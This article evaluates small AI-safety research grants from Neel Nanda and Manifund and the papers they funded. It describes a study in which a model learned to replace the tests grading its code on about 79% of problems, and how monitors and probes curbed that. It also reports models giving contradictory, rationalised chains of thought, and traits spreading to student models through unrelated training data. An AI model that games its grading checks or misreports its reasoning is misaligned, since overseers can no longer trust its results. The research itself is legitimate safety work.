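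*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of this effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. The researchers found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in its activity with and without the instruction to love cats. Training on the lists gave the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher as it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the effect, and reversing the change in the student along its own vector eliminated more than half.

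The explanation also helps predict which traits will spread. Of 16 animals tested on one model, four had vectors that never changed the model's stated favourite, and the students did not learn to prefer any of those four. But the vector does not account for the whole effect. The results were weaker when the researchers trained one of the models for longer, and they could not fully explain why the effect depends on the training algorithm.

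Nanda wrote in the Manifund entry for the $19,200 grant that the paper was forthcoming and that the trainees' unfunded months were already over. The paper thanks MATS and does not mention Manifund. The trainees may have counted on being paid, but the money probably arrived too late to affect most of the work.

Wong's grant produced *Steering RL Training*, which Wong posted on 29 December 2025. It is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task. Wong trained a small model on programming problems but left a loophole that let it replace the tests used to grade its answers. The model found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it was using it on about 79% of problems.

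Wong then added monitors to flag cheating, and either penalised the flagged answers or left them out of training. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and leaving answers out reduced it to 0.9%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, also stopped the cheating when combined with penalties, though it was right only 80% of the time. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse, with cheating averaging 15%. But Wong ran each setting only three times, and a single failed run produced most of that average, so the difference could easily be chance.

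Other people have found the work useful. Michael Clark, who uses Wong's code, wrote on Manifund that it replicates and speeds up research. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* added a second test, in which a medical chatbot earns rewards for flattery. The paper appeared at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* extended the work again.

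A retroactive grant like Wong's pays for work already done, so it cannot cause that work. It can encourage future trainees to start before they have funding, but only if they expect to be reimbursed and can afford to wait.

### A month's head start

Around the end of 2024, Nanda gave Iván Arcuschin and Jett Janiak $11,000 to start a MATS project on unfaithful chains of thought a month early. Each received $5,000 for living expenses and $500 for computing.

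They originally planned to detect unfaithful reasoning with probes. They had been using an existing set of yes/no questions, preceded by examples whose answers were all yes or all no, which pushes a model towards repeating that answer. Their best probe had identified unfaithful reasoning with 81% accuracy. Arcuschin reported on Manifund that during the funded month they realised the existing questions did not work for models trained to follow instructions. They wrote new ones that compared two things in both orders, such as whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile and whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, even if its reasoning for each answer looks sensible.

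These questions became the basis of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which appeared at ICML in 2026. The researchers put 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 leading models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of pairs counted as unfaithful ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

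In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, on the grounds that they were in different hemispheres. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" meant little for places on different continents. The models may be making up reasons for an answer they were already likely to give. The researchers found some sign of this bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, but they could not rule out that rewording a question just changes which facts a model recalls.

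The grant mainly added one month, because MATS was already going to pay for the months that followed. Arcuschin called the grant "instrumental", and the month was productive, but the pair would probably have discovered the problem with the old questions soon after starting anyway.

Krzyzanowski's $2,000 grant went into the same paper. He had planned to spend two to four weeks collecting 100 to 200 examples of unfaithful reasoning on school mathematics problems, and needed the money only for computing and language-model fees. Conmy, who was supervising both projects, suggested combining them. This delayed the dataset, but Conmy wrote on Manifund that he thought an influential paper was more important than releasing early data. Krzyzanowski became one of the paper's three equal first authors. The paper also covers illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics problems, which is close to his original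 subject, and its authors released their data and code. The grant produced a larger result than he had promised, but took longer.

### Sharing the cost with other funders

The $6,000 for detecting false statements supported a project with several other backers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tried to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. They used Claude with web search to check such details in thousands of long answers, then trained probes to predict Claude's verdicts from the internal activity of the model that had written the answers.

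On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best probe scored 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. An older method, which asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies, scored 0.71. When set to wrongly flag one in ten genuine details, the probe catches about 70% of the invented ones. The researchers said this was not reliable enough for practical use, because substantially reducing false statements would mean withholding about half of the correct answers. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in a set of passages, Claude found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had not changed.

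Obeso and colleagues credit Nanda's regrant as additional funding, along with donated computing and support from the LTFF and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Nanda expected his grant to "help unblock the project", so it may have mattered more than its size suggests. The project is only partly an example of funding beginners, because one of the two applicants, Javier Ferrando, already had more than ten first-author papers at leading conferences, according to the proposal on Manifund.

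The evidence that the money mattered is better for a team of four MATS trainees who received $16,047 for computing in 2024. They were developing gradient routing, a way of controlling which parts of a neural network learn from which training data. Alex Cloud, one of the four, reported on Manifund that the funding was "critical" for obtaining one set of results in the team's paper. The grant also paid for experiments on larger language models, and those experiments shaped the team's later work.

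Cloud then joined the Anthropic Fellows Program and was one of two lead authors on *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the effect of that name. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. Nanda's two trainees later set out to explain the effect. The computing grant may have had little to do with the discovery, but funders who back a person more than a project hope for later discoveries like this one.

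### A negative result, and the turn away from SAEs

Lovis Heindrich's $11,000 grant paid for most of the labour on one project. The plan was to trace how SAE features work together inside a model. But Heindrich found that features behaved inconsistently even across examples of the same subject, such as cybersecurity, and decided to test whether a feature stands for the same idea in different settings.

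*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information available. The researchers picked the features that worked best on questions about short passages and tested them on four other sets, including equations with missing values and questions about celebrities' ages. On the original questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and an ordinary probe about 90%. On the other sets, some features did well and others did little better than chance. The probe's accuracy also varied widely, but no feature reliably beat it across all four sets, and combining features did not solve the problem.

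This result is stronger evidence against the usual way of choosing features than against SAEs themselves. For some of the other sets, the researchers found good features that their original search had missed. They tested only one family of models. A workshop at ICML 2025 accepted the paper. Heindrich worked on it full-time for three months and part-time for another five, and spent the whole grant on salary because an Oxford research group paid for computing and travel.

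Heindrich's grant was one of three that Nanda made in 2024 for research on SAEs, along with those to Taggart and McGrath. Together they came to $70,000, or 40% of everything he has given to research projects. Nanda's team moved away from SAEs in 2025. The better training methods that Taggart and McGrath were working on are worth less if fewer people use SAEs, but Heindrich's evidence that SAE features can be unreliable is worth more, because it helps researchers decide whether to use SAEs at all. Nanda's team might well have changed course without Heindrich's grant, though, because a 2024 comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes, which Nanda co-wrote and Heindrich and colleagues cite, also had mixed results.

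Other researchers have kept using SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), members of its fellowship programme still called them "a valuable tool". It would also be unfair to judge the 2024 grants entirely by what happened later, since other leading labs were enthusiastic about SAEs at the time. But Nanda had bet heavily on one technique. Hits-based giving works better when failures are independent, and grants that depend on the same technique tend to disappoint together.

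### How many of the grants worked?

Four of the 15 research grants on Nanda's Manifund page have little to show for them and are not in the table below. They total $24,000, of which Nanda seems to have got $18,500 back.

| Public outcome | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study | 7 | $73,147 | 48% |
| Stalled project with no visible research (Taggart) | 1 | $55,000 | 36% |
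| No final report (McGrath) | 1 | $4,000 | 3% |
| No public report, 2026 | 2 | $20,400 | 13% |

The last row covers two grants, "Interpretability research feb-jun" ($15,000) and "Interpretability research spring 2026" ($5,400). Nanda made both in the summer of 2026, and judging by their titles, they too paid for work already done. That work may still lead to papers.

Seven of the 11 grants produced a published study, but they account for less than half the money because Taggart's grant was large. All seven went to people who had supervisors. Conmy supervised both projects on unfaithful reasoning, Heindrich had three senior co-authors, and the other four grants went to projects that grew out of MATS. Taggart worked alone. The pattern fits the view that junior researchers do better with help, but mentors also choose people they expect to succeed.

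A published paper is weak evidence that a grant helped. According to Nanda, all of his recent trainees who reached the main research phase published a paper as co-first author at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. If nearly everyone in the programme publishes, little of the credit for another paper can go to an additional small grant. Cloud's account is more informative because it identifies results that depended on the money, although grantees have an obvious reason to speak well of their funders.

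### Manifund's list of successes

Manifund has a longer record than Nanda. It published six of its best results since 2023 in a 2026 appeal for donations, and chose them with help from Claude, which ranked its past regrants. The six entries cover about $741,000 of grants, and few resemble a small grant to a beginner.

Joseph Bloom had been working independently on interpretability for six months when Chen and Abramovitch gave him $25,000 in July 2023, enough for another six. During that time he released SAELens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and collaborated with DeepMind. Heindrich and colleagues later thanked him and the library's developers. He went on to train with Nanda in MATS and, according to MATS, now heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Interest in SAEs has declined since he received the grant, but his skills and reputation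 have remained useful. He might have stayed in the field without the Manifund grant.

Manifund lists Bloom together with Neuronpedia, which received $2,500. Neuronpedia began as a game and became a set of interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Long received $7,200 and a year later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. But he was already an expert when Becker funded him.

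The larger grants are less comparable to small grants for junior researchers. A doctoral student and an undergraduate ran the project behind the WMDP benchmark, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, but their grant was $190,000 and paid for consultants to write some 3,600 questions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, received $38,000. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, received $335,000 after it had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

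### The Timaeus calculation

The largest claim in the appeal is the $7.6 million value that Manifund puts on its grant to Timaeus. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* gives the calculation. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits Timaeus with 20%, or $32 million, of the $160 million that Resolution received in 2026. Manifund calls this share conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

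growth = $32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

value of Manifund's stake = 53 × $143,000 ≈ $7.6 million

The result depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. If it deserves half, the stake is worth about $19 million, but at 10% the stake is worth $3.8 million, less than the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on regranting. The stake would equal that spending at about 14%.

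Manifund also treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that the organisation sells the same share of its "impact equity" every year. Even under those assumptions, the calculation leaves out dilution: when a company sells new shares, earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year from 2024 to 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept only 51% of their original share, and Manifund's stake would be worth about $3.9 million.

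A bigger problem is that donors to a charity do not own shares, and the $160 million is a cost to another funder, not a benefit. Richardson, a Manifund staff member, wrote in a review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. Jesse Hoogland, who led the original project, said that the grant let the team start months earlier and that its public record helped attract other funders. As with Arcuschin and Janiak, the best-supported benefit is that the work started sooner.

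### The grants Manifund liked less

Richardson also called three grants poor fits for regranting. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson worried might speed up AI development. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the organisation he runs. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson feared was growing too quickly. Hendrycks objected to being included, and Gleave stood by his grant. Chen added that the grants were not necessarily bad, but that donors could have supported these organisations in other ways.

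Richardson's favourites included the *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, which Nanda had helped to fund with $8,000. The early money attracted another $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. The review received about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Nanda was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

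Chen noticed that each of the three poor fits was a grant of $100,000 or more from a single, very busy regrantor to an established organisation that already had plenty of money. These warning signs don't apply to a grant of a few thousand dollars to a student. Manifund has published no comparable review of its failed small grants.
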